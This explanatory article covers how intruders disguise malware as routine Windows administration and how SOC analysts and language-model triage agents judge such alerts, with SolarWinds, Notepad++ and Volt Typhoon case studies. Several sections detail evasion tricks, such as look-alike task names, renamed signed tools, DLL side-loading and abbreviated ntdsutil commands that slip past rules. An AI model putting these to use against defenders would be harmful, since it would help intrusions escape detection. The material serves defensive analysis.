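# Masquerading and Living off the Land: Intrusions That Look Like Routine Administration, and How Analysts and Language Models Judge Them

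## What makes an intrusion look like routine administration?

Masquerading and living off the land are two techniques intruders use to make their activity on a computer network look like the work of its administrators. Masquerading means giving a file, service, task, account or app the name or appearance of something legitimate. Living off the land means carrying out the intrusion with tools already present or trusted in the victim's environment, so the intruder needs to bring in little or no software.

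The techniques work because intruders and administrators need to do many of the same things, such as logging in to servers, running commands on remote machines and setting programs to start automatically. These actions are dual-use, meaning that the action alone does not show whether an intruder or an administrator performed it. Analysts have to judge that from the records, and sometimes a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to read and write text, now makes the judgment instead.

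### How a security operations center handles an alert

In many organizations, the security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors systems for intrusions and handles alerts, judges whether activity is an intrusion or routine administration. A SOC typically has 2 to 10 people, according to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026).

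The team depends on two kinds of software. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each computer and records activity, such as which program started which other program. The security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs and alerts from EDR, firewalls, login servers and other sources, and lets analysts search them in one place. Both contain detection rules, which describe patterns worth checking, and both raise an alert when recorded activity matches a rule. Most of a SOC's work starts with an alert. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports the results of a yearly survey by the training organization SANS. When asked what triggers a response, 86% of respondents named endpoint alerts, 78% named automated SIEM alerts, and 63% named evidence from analysts who had looked for intruders without an alert.

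Alert triage is the first decision about an alert, whether to close it or escalate it for investigation. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes triage in a university SOC where researchers on the project took jobs as entry-level analysts. An analyst there, usually a student, claims an alert from the queue and reads its addresses, times and event type. The analyst then looks up more context in the SIEM and in public databases of known malicious addresses, writes down the findings, and either closes the alert or passes it to a second-tier analyst. Second-tier analysts know the network better and have more access to internal systems that might explain the alert, but first-tier analysts decide which alerts reach them, often by unwritten rules of thumb.

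Escalating harmless activity wastes an analyst's time, but closing an alert on a real attack (a false negative) may let the attack continue. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review.

### Faulty rules and benign triggers

Alerts on harmless activity come about in two ways, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

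Sometimes a false alarm is the fault of the detection rule. One alert at the university SOC warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request, because the traffic seemed to contain the database function REVERSE. The request was for an ordinary image whose file name included "Reverse(1)", and a better rule would not have flagged it.

In other cases the rule correctly matches the activity it was written to detect, but that activity is legitimate. This is called a benign trigger. Moosmann and colleagues used one from a working SOC in their study. A server running Nessus, a network vulnerability scanner, produced 15 alerts from 2,034 logged events within four hours. The server was probing other machines, much as an attacker would, but the asset database identified it as the company's own scanner. The researchers class the alert as trivial for an analyst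 who has that context and relevant for one who does not.

Benign triggers can make up a large share of a SOC's alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115 million network alerts that the SOC of an American supercomputing center collected between 2018 and 2022. They classified 49% as benign triggers and at least 27% as failed attack attempts, and linked 0.01% to successful attacks. The center's research network is unusually open and the data include no EDR alerts, so the proportions may be quite different for the endpoint activity discussed here.

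Researchers disagree on whether a benign trigger counts as a "false positive". Yang and colleagues distinguish the two, using a definition from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an interview study of SOC staff. Moosmann and colleagues classify the Nessus scan as a false positive. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An engineer can fix a rule that mistakes an image for an attack, but can't make a rule that correctly detects scanning ignore legitimate scans unless something in the data distinguishes them from hostile ones. An intruder who imitates administrators is trying to remove that difference.

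### Masquerading, living off the land and timing

An innocent explanation is a benign reading that fits the recorded event. Most innocent explanations are true, as expected when benign triggers are common. A cover story is an innocent explanation that the intruder set up.

An intruder can make malicious activity look routine through names, tools and timing. In masquerading, the intruder gives a malicious program the file name of a Windows component, or gives a new account a name like those of the service accounts around it. In living off the land, the intruder uses a program that the IT department might run every week, so its use seems to need no explanation. The intruder can also act when administrators do, during working hours or in an announced maintenance window. One intrusion can use all three methods.

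When an intruder gives a malicious file a trusted name, the name is false, and an analyst can sometimes expose it by checking the file itself. When an intruder uses a legitimate tool already on the system, or works at an hour when administrators are usually active, nothing is false, so evidence against the innocent reading has to come from something other than the tool's identity or the timing.

Disguising an intrusion as routine administration differs from tampering with the logs. An intruder who tampers may forge entries for things that never happened or delete logs, which leaves a gap and can itself be a clue (Windows writes an event when someone clears its security log). The usual defense against both is to send copies of the logs promptly to a system that the intruder cannot alter. Copies don't help against a disguise, because the original logs are accurate. If an intruder names a task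 after a backup product, the log records that name correctly, and the analyst still has to determine what the task is for.

### A running example

Later sections return to the following invented case. At 22:10 on a Tuesday, an administrator's account uses PsExec to create a scheduled task on a file server, with a name like that of a backup vendor's updater. PsExec is a Microsoft remote administration tool for running commands on another computer. Its digital signature shows that the file came from Microsoft and hasn't been changed since it was signed. A scheduled task makes Windows start a program at a set time or after a set event. The new task triggers an EDR rule for remotely created tasks, and an alert appears in the queue.

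| What the log records | If an administrator did it | If an intruder did it |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator's account | The account's owner is at work | Someone has stolen the password or taken over a session |
| Tuesday, 22:10 | Maintenance waits until staff have stopped using the server | The owner is away and less likely to notice |
| PsExec, signed by Microsoft | It is a convenient way to run one command on a distant server | The tool is trusted, and the intruder need not bring another |
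| A file server | It holds the data that needs backing up | It holds the data worth stealing or encrypting |
| A new scheduled task | Updaters commonly run on a schedule | The task will start the intruder's program again after a restart |
| A name like a backup vendor's updater | The task is the updater | A reviewer will probably read past it |

Every cell in the table is compatible with the log. For instance, the log records which account was used, and the reader infers who was using it. The middle column makes sense as a whole as evening backup maintenance, but that doesn't help much, because the right-hand column also makes sense as a ransomware attack.

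The alert is missing most of the information that would help an analyst judge it: which program the task starts, which computer the PsExec connection came from, whether the company uses this backup vendor, and whether anybody approved the work. An analyst with a SIEM may be able to find the first two in a few minutes. Checking the vendor requires an inventory of the company's software. Any record of approval is probably in another department's ticketing system.

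### How a language model is put into triage

The main argument for handing triage to software is the volume of alerts. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the company TandemTrace, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts. The arithmetic is correct (750 hours of work a day), but no SOC has to spend ten minutes on every alert.

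In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined SOC workflow. These figures cover every use of such tools in a SOC, so the share of respondents who let a model triage alerts may well be smaller.

A model that does triage usually works as an agent, meaning that the software around it lets it run searches and read the results before it answers. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built for the university SOC starts from a ticket. It can query two SIEM products, public reputation services, the records of which device had which network address, and the asset inventory. For one alert about traffic to a known malicious domain, it found the connection in the logs, checked the domain's reputation, traced the external address to an internal one and then to a device, and looked up the device's owner. It then wrote a report with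 a verdict, its reasons, the evidence and recommended actions. The model runs on the SOC's own machines because the data is not allowed to leave the organization.

Commercial products follow much the same course with less human involvement. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the company's agent starts by default five minutes after an alert, to allow for events that are still arriving, and takes about 60 seconds on average. It begins with the alert and its metadata, and if the alert looks low-risk at that point the investigation ends there. Otherwise the agent gathers context:

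- the process tree, which shows what program started what
- prevalence, meaning when the organization first and last saw a given file or address
- threat intelligence on files, addresses and domains
- related network traffic, and the tags and priority of the case that the alert belongs to.

It may then choose and run further searches. It returns a disposition (true or false positive), a confidence level and a written explanation.

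In the running example, checking threat intelligence would presumably turn up nothing bad about PsExec, a genuine Microsoft file, and checking prevalence would show that it is common in any company whose administrators use it. Both results are correct and favor the innocent reading, which is why an intruder would choose the tool. Prevalence data could also expose the intruder, though, if the task starts a program that no computer in the company has run before. Google's list of steps does not include a search for an approved change.

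What happens after a verdict of "benign" depends on the product. At the university, an analyst reads each report and can send the agent back to look again. The agent first reported the image file as an attack, then changed its verdict after the analyst told it to examine the actual traffic. The builders ran the test themselves on eight tickets, so it shows how such a system fits into a SOC better than how well it performs. CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, says that its agent returns a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation, and that the customer's security team decides what to do with the alert.

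Other products can go further. Google Cloud advertises that its agent helps automate alert closure. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* gives Google's own count of more than 5 million alerts investigated, and reports that the company keeps analysts in control of "critical, high-impact actions". Closing one alert among thousands probably would not count as such an action.

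Microsoft's documentation for its Security Alert Triage Agent is the most explicit. The agent resolves alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it classifies an alert as malicious. It records its reasons either way, and an analyst can overturn the classification, but the documented process doesn't require anyone to confirm a benign verdict. For now the running example would not reach this agent, which handles email that users have reported and, in preview, some cloud and identity alerts. These include alerts about suspicious use of cron, the Linux counterpart of scheduled tasks, but none from Windows computers. Google's agent does accept Windows event logs and records from several EDR products.

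When alerts judged benign are closed automatically, nobody has a reason to review a mistaken "benign" verdict, whereas a mistaken "malicious" one reaches a person who can correct it. This would be a serious defect if models believed cover stories too readily. To decide whether they do, we need to know whether accepting an innocent explanation is an error at all, and whether language models accept such explanations more often than the evidence warrants. On the first question, an analyst who rejected every innocent explanation would escalate nearly the whole queue and would nearly always be wrong, so a sound policy may still miss some attacks.

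## How are programs, services and scheduled tasks disguised as system components?

An intruder who disguises a program as part of Windows usually gives it a name that analysts see every day. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists the known variations. Its entry for technique T1036, *Masquerading* (2017), also includes renaming a genuine Windows tool.

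The catalogue divides masquerading into twelve sub-techniques, listed in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1036 Masquerading*. Intruders mostly disguise programs, services and scheduled tasks by borrowing a name or location, renaming a utility, giving a task or service a look-alike name, or adding a false signature. Other sub-techniques cover objects such as files and accounts. An intruder may name a web backdoor test.gif so that it passes for an image (MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading: Masquerade File Type*), or name a new account like one that backup software uses (MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading: Masquerade Account Name*).

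### Borrowed names and locations

The name svchost.exe appears repeatedly in the examples in MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading: Match Legitimate Resource Name or Location* (2020). Windows uses the real svchost.exe to run its services, and a typical computer has dozens of copies running at once, so an analyst has good reason to ignore one more in a list of processes.

A disguised program often has the name of a system file but runs from the wrong folder. Windows normally runs svchost.exe from C:\Windows\System32, and its parent process (the program that started it) is normally services.exe. The malware Elise could save itself as svchost.exe in a folder of the user's application data, where that file does not belong. EDR software records the path when a program starts, so an analyst can check it in seconds.

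Other names differ slightly from the original. DynoWiper, a program that destroys data, has been named schtask.exe, one letter short of the Windows tool schtasks.exe. The group APT39 used mfevtpse.exe, which differs by one letter from the name of a McAfee file. Another group wrote "Chrome Update" with some Cyrillic letters that look the same as Latin ones. A reader could easily miss these differences, but software that compares the names character by character would detect them.

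The path check is less useful when the intruder has enough access to write to a trusted folder. The malware OwaAuth had the same name as a genuine Microsoft Exchange library and was placed in an Exchange folder next to the one where the genuine library belongs. An analyst would have to know Exchange well to notice. MITRE ATT&CK recommends also comparing the file's metadata, hash and parent process with those of the legitimate program. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, so files with different contents have different hashes even if their names match.

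Prevalence data can help as well. Computers with the same version of Windows have identical copies of its components, which arrive with the installation or an update. If the hash of a supposed Windows component is found on only one server and first appeared last Tuesday night, the file is probably not part of Windows. Rarity is weaker evidence against other software, because a script that an administrator wrote for one server is also rare, and so is every new release on its first day.

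### Renamed utilities

Some detection rules identify a tool by its file name, so an intruder may rename it to avoid them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading: Rename Legitimate Utilities* (2020) gives the example of the group Daggerfly, which ran a copy of the Windows program rundll32.exe as dbengin.exe. The ransomware group INC Ransom renamed PsExec, the tool in the running example, to winupd to suggest Windows Update.

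A Microsoft program renamed "winupd" keeps its valid signature, because renaming a file does not change its contents. An analyst who checks the signature correctly concludes that the program comes from Microsoft, which makes it seem more likely that "winupd" is a legitimate updater.

An analyst can often identify a renamed program by its original file name. Developers usually build this name into the descriptive data in the program's header, and renaming the file doesn't change it. If the header contains the name PsExec but the file is called winupd, the analyst knows that PsExec ran.

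The header's reliability depends on whether the file has a valid signature. A valid signature covers the header as well as the code, so the name there is the developer's own, and a different filename is solid evidence of renaming. The builder of an unsigned file can write anything in the header, so a matching filename is little evidence that the file is genuine. The malware ZLib, for instance, carried version information copied from Realtek, Nvidia or Synaptics software.

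Administrators sometimes rename a tool to keep two versions side by side, so a renamed program isn't proof of an intrusion. The header shows which program ran, but the analyst still has to find out why somebody ran it.

### Look-alike tasks and services

Whoever creates a scheduled task or service chooses its name and description, and Windows does not check that a task named after a vendor is connected to that vendor. MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading: Masquerade Task or Service* (2020) lists dozens of cases. The Qilin ransomware created a task called TVInstallRestore to mimic the remote-support product TeamViewer. Operators of the Maze ransomware launched it through tasks named "Windows Update Security" and "Google Chrome Security Update".

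A service's description can be as convincing as its name. The data-destroying malware Shamoon installed a service called "Microsoft Network Realtime Inspection Service" and described it as guarding against attacks on network time protocols. A later version called its service "MaintenaceSrv", a misspelling that reveals the disguise to an attentive reader.

Few people know the names of all the tasks that genuine updaters create, so they first assume that a task named like one of these is genuine. Looking for unfamiliar names would also miss some cases. The Black Basta ransomware deleted the genuine Windows fax service and created its own under the name FAX, so a list of service names would have looked the same before and after. The group APT41 changed existing, legitimate tasks to run its malware, which leaves a record of a changed task rather than a new one.

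The most useful fact is what the task or service starts. In the running example, suppose the new task starts a program from the backup vendor's own folder, the program has the vendor's valid signature, and every other server with the product has the same task. This evidence supports an innocent explanation much more strongly than the name alone could. If the task instead starts an unsigned file that exists only on this server, the name is probably a disguise. MITRE ATT&CK's detection advice likewise pairs the look-alike name with the untrusted program that runs afterwards. MITRE ATT&CK also warns that preventive controls can't easily stop this technique because it abuses ordinary system features.

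A scheduled task can also run a genuine Windows tool such as PowerShell and pass it a command. The tool's path, signer and header will then all be legitimate, so an analyst can tell only from the command that the task doesn't do what its name suggests.

### False and copied signatures

An intruder can copy the signature data from a signed program and attach it to a malicious one. The copied signature fails validation because it was calculated from different contents. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading: Invalid Code Signature* (2020), such files may still look legitimate to users, and security tools may mishandle them. Parts of the Regin espionage malware had false certificates in the names of Microsoft and Broadcom.

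Logs often keep the signer's name and the validation result in separate fields. An analyst who reads "Microsoft" in the first and doesn't check the second will assume the file is Microsoft's. Elastic's published detection rule *Image Loaded with Invalid Signature* uses the validation result. It raises an alert when a program loads a library that was created or renamed only minutes earlier and whose signature fails validation. Validation can fail because the file's contents don't match the signature, or because the certificate doesn't trace back to an authority the computer trusts. Certificate failures also occur innocently, for example when a company signs in-house software with its own certificate and one computer isn't set up to trust it.

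Intruders can also steal or buy working certificates. MITRE ATT&CK's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020) treats this as a separate technique because the resulting signatures are valid. A valid signature shows only that somebody with access to the publisher's signing key signed the file, so the file may still be harmful and the publisher may not know about it.

### Side-loading

In side-loading, a genuine signed program loads a malicious library. Most Windows programs keep part of their code in separate library files, called DLLs, and many specify a library by its file name alone. Windows usually searches the program's folder early. If a malicious library with that name is in the folder, the program loads it and runs its code.

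The program itself can pass all the checks described so far. Its hash matches the vendor's release and its signature is valid, because the intruder has not changed it. The malicious code runs inside the genuine program's process, so EDR software records the code's network connections and commands under the program's name. The malware Goopy was disguised as goopdate.dll, a Google library, and placed next to a genuine GoogleUpdate.exe, so the file names were consistent too.

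The evidence against an innocent explanation is that the library usually lacks the program vendor's signature and the program often runs from a folder where its vendor would not install it. An analyst can check the library only if the EDR software recorded that the program loaded it. A single program may load dozens of libraries, so recording every load produces many events, and some organizations keep only some of them.

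### The Notepad++ update compromise

Notepad++ is a free text editor that many programmers and administrators use. In June 2025, intruders compromised its hosting provider and redirected update traffic to malicious servers until December, according to Splunk's *Analytics Story*. Rapid7's *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that they did not need a flaw in the editor and delivered malware only to selected targets. The editor's maintainer, Don Ho, disclosed the compromise on February 2, 2026, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese Lotus Blossom APT linked to Notepad++ supply-chain attack*.

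Splunk describes three ways the attack infected computers, one of which used side-loading. Rapid7's *The Chrysalis Backdoor* (2026) reconstructs the side-loading infection from an affected computer. Notepad++ ran first, then its updater, GUP.exe, and then update.exe, a program that came from an outside address. Rapid7 found no definitive evidence of how the intruders had abused the update process on that computer.

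The installer, update.exe, created a hidden folder called Bluetooth in the user's application data and put three files there: BluetoothService.exe, a library called log.dll, and an encrypted file. BluetoothService.exe was a renamed copy of the Bitdefender Submission Wizard, a genuine program from an antivirus company. When it started, it loaded log.dll, which decrypted the third file and ran the backdoor in it, which Rapid7 named Chrysalis. Chrysalis could run commands, copy files to and from the computer, and remove itself. It installed itself as a Windows service to survive a restart, with a startup entry in the registry as a fallback.

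An alert on the new service would have given an analyst several things to check.

| Check | What it would show | Which reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Name | BluetoothService.exe, running as a service | Innocent: many computers run Bluetooth services |
| Hash and signature | An unaltered Bitdefender program | Innocent |
| Signer compared with name | An antivirus company's signature on a Bluetooth service | Intrusion |
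| Original file name | A Bitdefender name in the header | Intrusion: somebody renamed the program |
| Path | A hidden folder in a user's application data | Intrusion: Windows keeps its own services elsewhere |
| Parent process | An installer that ran after the Notepad++ updater | Unclear: updaters do start installers, but a text editor has no need of a Bluetooth service |
| Library | A log.dll that is not Bitdefender's | Intrusion |

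The name and the signature are each reassuring alone, but they contradict each other. In a company that uses Bitdefender, the program might be on every computer, so a search for its hash could falsely reassure an analyst. A search for the hash of log.dll, or for programs running from that folder, would probably find very few computers.

The backdoor also disguised its traffic by identifying itself as the Chrome browser and using web addresses in the format of chat requests to the AI company DeepSeek. Rapid7 thinks the intruders were trying to blend in with such traffic.

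Rapid7 found another false name on the same computer. The log showed a program called svchost.exe running from C:\ProgramData\USOShared, a folder associated with Windows Update. The program was no longer there, but its hash matched no known version of svchost.exe, and its command-line arguments made sense for the Tiny C Compiler, not for a service host. A library belonging to that compiler was still in the folder. The investigators confirmed that the program was the compiler by repeating the command with a genuine copy, which loaded the intruders' code into memory. A search rule for the forensic tool Velociraptor now treats any program in that folder as being in a non-standard location.

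Rapid7 attributes the campaign with moderate confidence to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese espionage group, partly because of the disguise. The security company Symantec had reported in April 2025 that the group side-loaded libraries through genuine Trend Micro and Bitdefender programs (The Hacker News, 2026), and Rapid7 recognized the same renamed Bitdefender program loading a file called log.dll. An analyst who knew of Symantec's report could have identified the combination immediately.

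### The SolarWinds backdoor

The SolarWinds intruders left even fewer inconsistencies for analysts to find. In 2020 they placed a backdoor in a library of Orion, SolarWinds' product for monitoring and managing networks, before SolarWinds signed the library and distributed it in an ordinary update. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) disclosed the campaign and named the backdoor SUNBURST. FireEye's investigators later attributed the campaign to the group APT29.

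Unlike the library in the Notepad++ case, this one had a valid signature from its vendor, SolarWinds. It was also in the correct folder, and Orion's genuine host program loaded it. Checking prevalence would not have helped either, because every customer who had installed the update had the same file. Its first-seen date was the date of the update. The backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks, so an administrator would have been less likely to connect its first activity with the installation.

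SUNBURST disguised its traffic as the Orion Improvement Program, a genuine SolarWinds protocol. It marked its messages as Orion events, and the replies from the intruders' server looked like harmless data about software components. It also stored the information it collected about the computer in the configuration files of a legitimate Orion plugin. The weak point of the disguise was the destination, because the backdoor contacted subdomains of avsvmcloud.com, which is not a SolarWinds address. But the subdomains had names in the style of Amazon's cloud services, and many products send data to a cloud provider.

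Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) describes how the intruders installed a second program on a small number of chosen computers and tried to keep it separate from the backdoor. The backdoor wrote a script, usually named after a service or folder already on the computer, and changed a Windows setting so that the next routine start of a Windows process would launch the script. The script loaded the second program and then deleted the setting. An analyst who looked at the parent process would have seen Windows programs starting one another, with no connection to Orion.

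The malicious libraries had names similar to those of genuine files in the same folders. One, sbscmp30.dll, was in a folder where Windows keeps sbscmp10.dll, and another, AcWin.dll, was beside the genuine AcRes.dll. The version information in their headers imitated Windows components or programs such as 7-Zip. Some were actually built from the public source code of 7-Zip and another program, with malicious code added.

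The intruders disguised scheduled tasks in two ways. According to MITRE ATT&CK, they named tasks EventCacheManager and placed them in the folder of a Windows licensing component. According to FireEye, they also changed an existing, legitimate task to run their tool, then restored its original settings. This was harder to notice, because anyone who inspected the task afterwards would have found nothing wrong with it. FireEye recommends watching for brief changes to existing tasks, and for Windows tasks that start new or unknown programs.

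Some disguises left contradictions that an investigator could find. FireEye published a Windows log entry in which svchost.exe loaded a library without a Microsoft signature. That svchost.exe was in its genuine location, so the anomaly was the library's signer. Microsoft found a few libraries whose date of arrival on a computer was earlier than the build date in their headers, so at least one of the two dates must be false.

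The intruders also gave almost every computer its own version of the malware, with a different file name, folder and server address, so finding one copy gave defenders little to search for elsewhere. But this made each library rare, which would be odd for a Windows component that should exist in identical form on many computers. An organization could have used that clue only if it had collected records of library files from all its computers. The intruders also left gaps in the records by switching off event logging before periods of heavy activity and switching it on again afterwards.

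The same intruders used AdFind, a legitimate tool that searches an organization's directory of accounts and computers. They always renamed it and put it in a folder that looked like part of existing software. An analyst could still have identified AdFind from the file's header, but administrators use it too, so the analyst would then have had to work out from the command who was searching the directory and why.

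## Can a command reveal whether an administrator or an intruder ran it?

A command line is the text that starts a program, including the arguments that tell the program what to do. EDR software usually records it, so an analyst who finds AdFind on a server can often read what somebody searched for. Sometimes the text is enough to identify an intrusion. In other cases an administrator and an intruder would type the same command, so the analyst can't tell from the text which of them ran it.

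### Ordinary and abusive uses of the same tools

Windows includes many administration programs that intruders can also use. Security researchers call them living-off-the-land binaries, or LOLBins. As Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues note in *SENTINEL* (2026), the public catalogue LOLBAS lists at least 347 of them.

Some of these programs can do things that their names don't suggest. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Tian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of certutil, which manages the certificates that computers use to verify one another but can also download files from the internet and decode a program stored as text.

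| Tool | An administrator's use | An intruder's use | What to check in the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell | Running scripts for routine work | Running malicious code in memory, without saving a file | Encoded text that hides the script |
| WMI | Reading settings or starting programs on other computers | Exploring the network and running commands on it | The target computer and the program to start |
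| certutil | Managing certificates | Downloading or decoding malware | A web address or the decode option |
| bitsadmin | Managing file transfers | Downloading and starting malware | The source address and the destination folder |
| schtasks | Scheduling backups and updates | Restarting malware after a reboot | The program that the task starts |
| msbuild | Building software from a project file | Building and running malicious code from such a file | Often nothing, because the code is in the file |
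| ntdsutil | Backing up the database of accounts | Copying the database to steal passwords | Often nothing, because both need a snapshot |

The arguments are most informative when a tool has a narrow purpose. Certutil manages certificates, which doesn't involve downloading a program, so a web address in a certutil command needs an explanation. An administrator may use certutil as a quick way to fetch a file, so the address doesn't prove an intrusion, but the analyst can check it. When somebody uses schtasks to create a task, the arguments include the program that the task will start.

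An msbuild command may contain little more than the name of a project file. Ongun and colleagues found that even security experts sometimes could not tell from such a command whether it was malicious.

A series of commands can reveal more than any one of them. Shoeb and colleagues describe a sequence of whoami (which shows the current account), net user (which lists accounts), reg query (which reads Windows settings) and finally ntdsutil (which can copy the account database). Each command is routine, but together they fit an intruder who looks around and then copies that database. An administrator diagnosing a problem on an unfamiliar server might well run the first three, so the last command matters most, along with whether the account that ran it normally makes backups.

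### Remote management products

Many organizations also install products such as ScreenConnect, which let IT staff connect to a computer, transfer files and run commands. CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns in joint guidance with nine other agencies that such tools need high privileges. Some can run commands on every computer in a network, including the domain controllers, which check users' passwords.

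Intruders can install these products themselves. The security company Elastic confirmed 23 such cases in its late-2026 threat report and named ScreenConnect most often, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026). In one campaign, a fake digital invitation led to a hidden installation of ScreenConnect, which ran as a Windows service and connected to the attacker's server. Another intruder tried to create user accounts on a server, failed, and uploaded remote access software instead.

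Finding an extra remote management tool on a computer is weak evidence of an intrusion. Acronis, which sells such a tool, looked at more than 1.8 million computers that run it and found at least one other remote management or remote access tool on 63.1% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). Some of these tools support routine work, and others may remain from a previous IT provider. The proportion could be quite different on computers without Acronis's product. The server that the tool connects to is a better clue, since an analyst can ask whether the server belongs to the company or its IT provider.

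The Hacker News quotes a CrowdStrike report in which 82% of detections in 2025 involved no malware. That share depends on who CrowdStrike's customers are and what its software flags. It also includes intruders who simply log in with stolen passwords, so it doesn't measure how often intruders use LOLBins.

### The Volt Typhoon intrusions

Volt Typhoon, a group that works for the Chinese state, relied heavily on tools already in Windows. Microsoft and US agencies described its methods in May 2023. According to Shoeb and colleagues, the group broke into American communications, energy and water organizations and evaded commercial EDR products for more than 18 months.

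Shoeb and colleagues took 50 of the group's commands from Microsoft's and CISA's publications to test their own detection software. Twelve looked for remote access tools, eight collected credentials, seven explored the network, and six searched for SSH keys, which allow logins to other machines. The rest read browser profiles, secured continued access, moved to other computers or took data out. These counts depend on which commands the publications printed, so they don't show how often the intruders ran each one. An administrator taking inventory of a network might run many of the same queries.

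The group's use of ntdsutil shows why the text of a command may not reveal whether an administrator or an intruder ran it. On a domain controller, this tool can take a snapshot of the database that holds password hashes for the organization's accounts. An administrator keeps the snapshot to restore the database after a failure, while an intruder copies it and tries to recover the passwords elsewhere.

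A detection rule that looks only for "activate instance ntds" in the command would miss the abbreviation "ac i ntds", which CISA points out ntdsutil also accepts. An engineer can add the abbreviation, but the rule will still match legitimate backups.

### Why defenders could not tell the difference

CISA's guidance draws on investigations of real intrusions and on exercises in which government teams tested organizations' defenses. CISA's own teams often used LOLBins in these exercises, and defenders rarely detected them. In one real intrusion, the intruders took over a domain controller and kept long-term access, using living-off-the-land techniques throughout.

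Most of the reasons CISA gives concern what defenders knew about their own networks. Many organizations had no baseline, meaning a record of which accounts normally use which tools on which computers. Without one, an analyst who sees an account run ntdsutil can't tell whether that account does so every week or has never done so before.

Security teams also often worked separately from the IT department. They did not know its routines, which made it hard to build a baseline, and poor communication slowed their investigations. In large organizations an investigation could take several months, during which the intruders extended their access.

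Many organizations kept the default logging settings, which often omit the details an analyst needs to tell an intruder from an administrator. Some vendors charge extra for more detailed logs. Even with good logs, the few malicious commands are hard to find among the many harmless ones. Vulnerability scanners and automated accounts make this harder because they regularly perform privileged actions that look suspicious.

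Trust in the tools was another weakness. A LOLBin's valid signature can mislead defenders into thinking the program is safe for anyone to run. EDR vendors may make the same assumption, and administrators who worry that EDR will block their tools may ask for exceptions. CISA's teams found that administrators' regular use of PsExec had led to overly broad exceptions for it. An exception that covered everything PsExec does would suppress the alert in the running example.

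The guidance reports the agencies' experience without counting cases, so it can't show which weakness matters most or how much correcting it would improve detection. The agencies write that even organizations with mature defenses find it difficult to tell an intruder's activity from an administrator's, and that no method will detect or prevent all such intrusions.

### Classifiers that read command lines

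A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new ones. Researchers have trained classifiers to sort commands into malicious and benign, hoping that software can learn differences that are hard to write down as rules.

Ongun and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, describe their 2021 study as the first to apply machine learning to individual LOLBin commands. They used Microsoft EDR records of five tools, including certutil, bitsadmin and msbuild. Security experts had labeled 1,533 commands malicious and 454 benign. The benign commands were all false alarms from existing rules, which made the test harder than randomly chosen benign commands would have.

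The software splits a command and its parent's command into words. It represents each word as numbers that reflect the words usually found around it, and it scores how strongly each word suggests an attack with that particular tool. A set of decision trees then classifies the whole command. On average, the classifier identified 96% of the malicious commands, and 96% of the commands it flagged were malicious. Its false-positive rate averaged 2.0%.

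These results would look worse in a real company. More than three quarters of the labeled commands were malicious, but nearly all the commands in a company's logs are harmless. A false-positive rate of 2% would produce 200 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless commands of this kind, probably far more than the number of real attacks.

The word scores also show what the classifier had learned. The words it weighted most heavily as malicious included "aptsimulator" and "attackiq", the names of products that security teams use to simulate attacks. A real intruder has no reason to type either. Words such as "install", "plugin" and "jetbrains" (a maker of programming tools) counted as benign, and an intruder can easily put those into a file name. Ongun and colleagues acknowledged that intruders might add harmless-looking words. They expected the classifier's other inputs to limit the effect, but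 left testing this for later work.

Labeling commands takes experts' time, so the study also tried active learning, in which the software selects the commands that an expert should label next. It selected the commands it classified with the least confidence and those that looked most unusual. With about 160 labels in total, it found at least 97% of the malicious commands for every tool. An expert then labeled three rounds of 50 new commands, and agreed with 58% of the software's malicious classifications in the first round and 73% in the third. The software had selected commands that were hard to classify, but an intruder who imitates administrators will also produce such commands.

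### Results on Volt Typhoon's commands

Shoeb and colleagues built SENTINEL to cope better with commands that intruders have disguised. One part, a language model, interprets the words in a command. Another reads the command character by character, so it can still recognize patterns when an intruder has split or encoded the words. A third compares up to five commands from the same hour, and a fourth looks for unusual commands.

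The researchers collected 6,613 benign commands, more than half of them from the logs of 50 company workstations, and 436 malicious ones. They trained SENTINEL and several simpler classifiers on most of this data, then tested them on the 50 Volt Typhoon commands and 50 benign commands that used the same tools.

| Classifier | Accuracy on commands like the training data | Accuracy on the Volt Typhoon test | Volt Typhoon commands caught |
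|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, based on word frequencies | 98.7% | 70% | 50% |
| BERT, an older language model | 99.3% | 74% | 58% |
| SENTINEL | 99.4% | 92% | 94% |

The first column of figures is misleading because about 94% of the collected commands were benign, so a program that labeled every command benign would have been about 94% accurate without catching any attacks. The simpler classifiers missed around half of the Volt Typhoon commands, even though their accuracy on familiar data was nearly 99% or higher.

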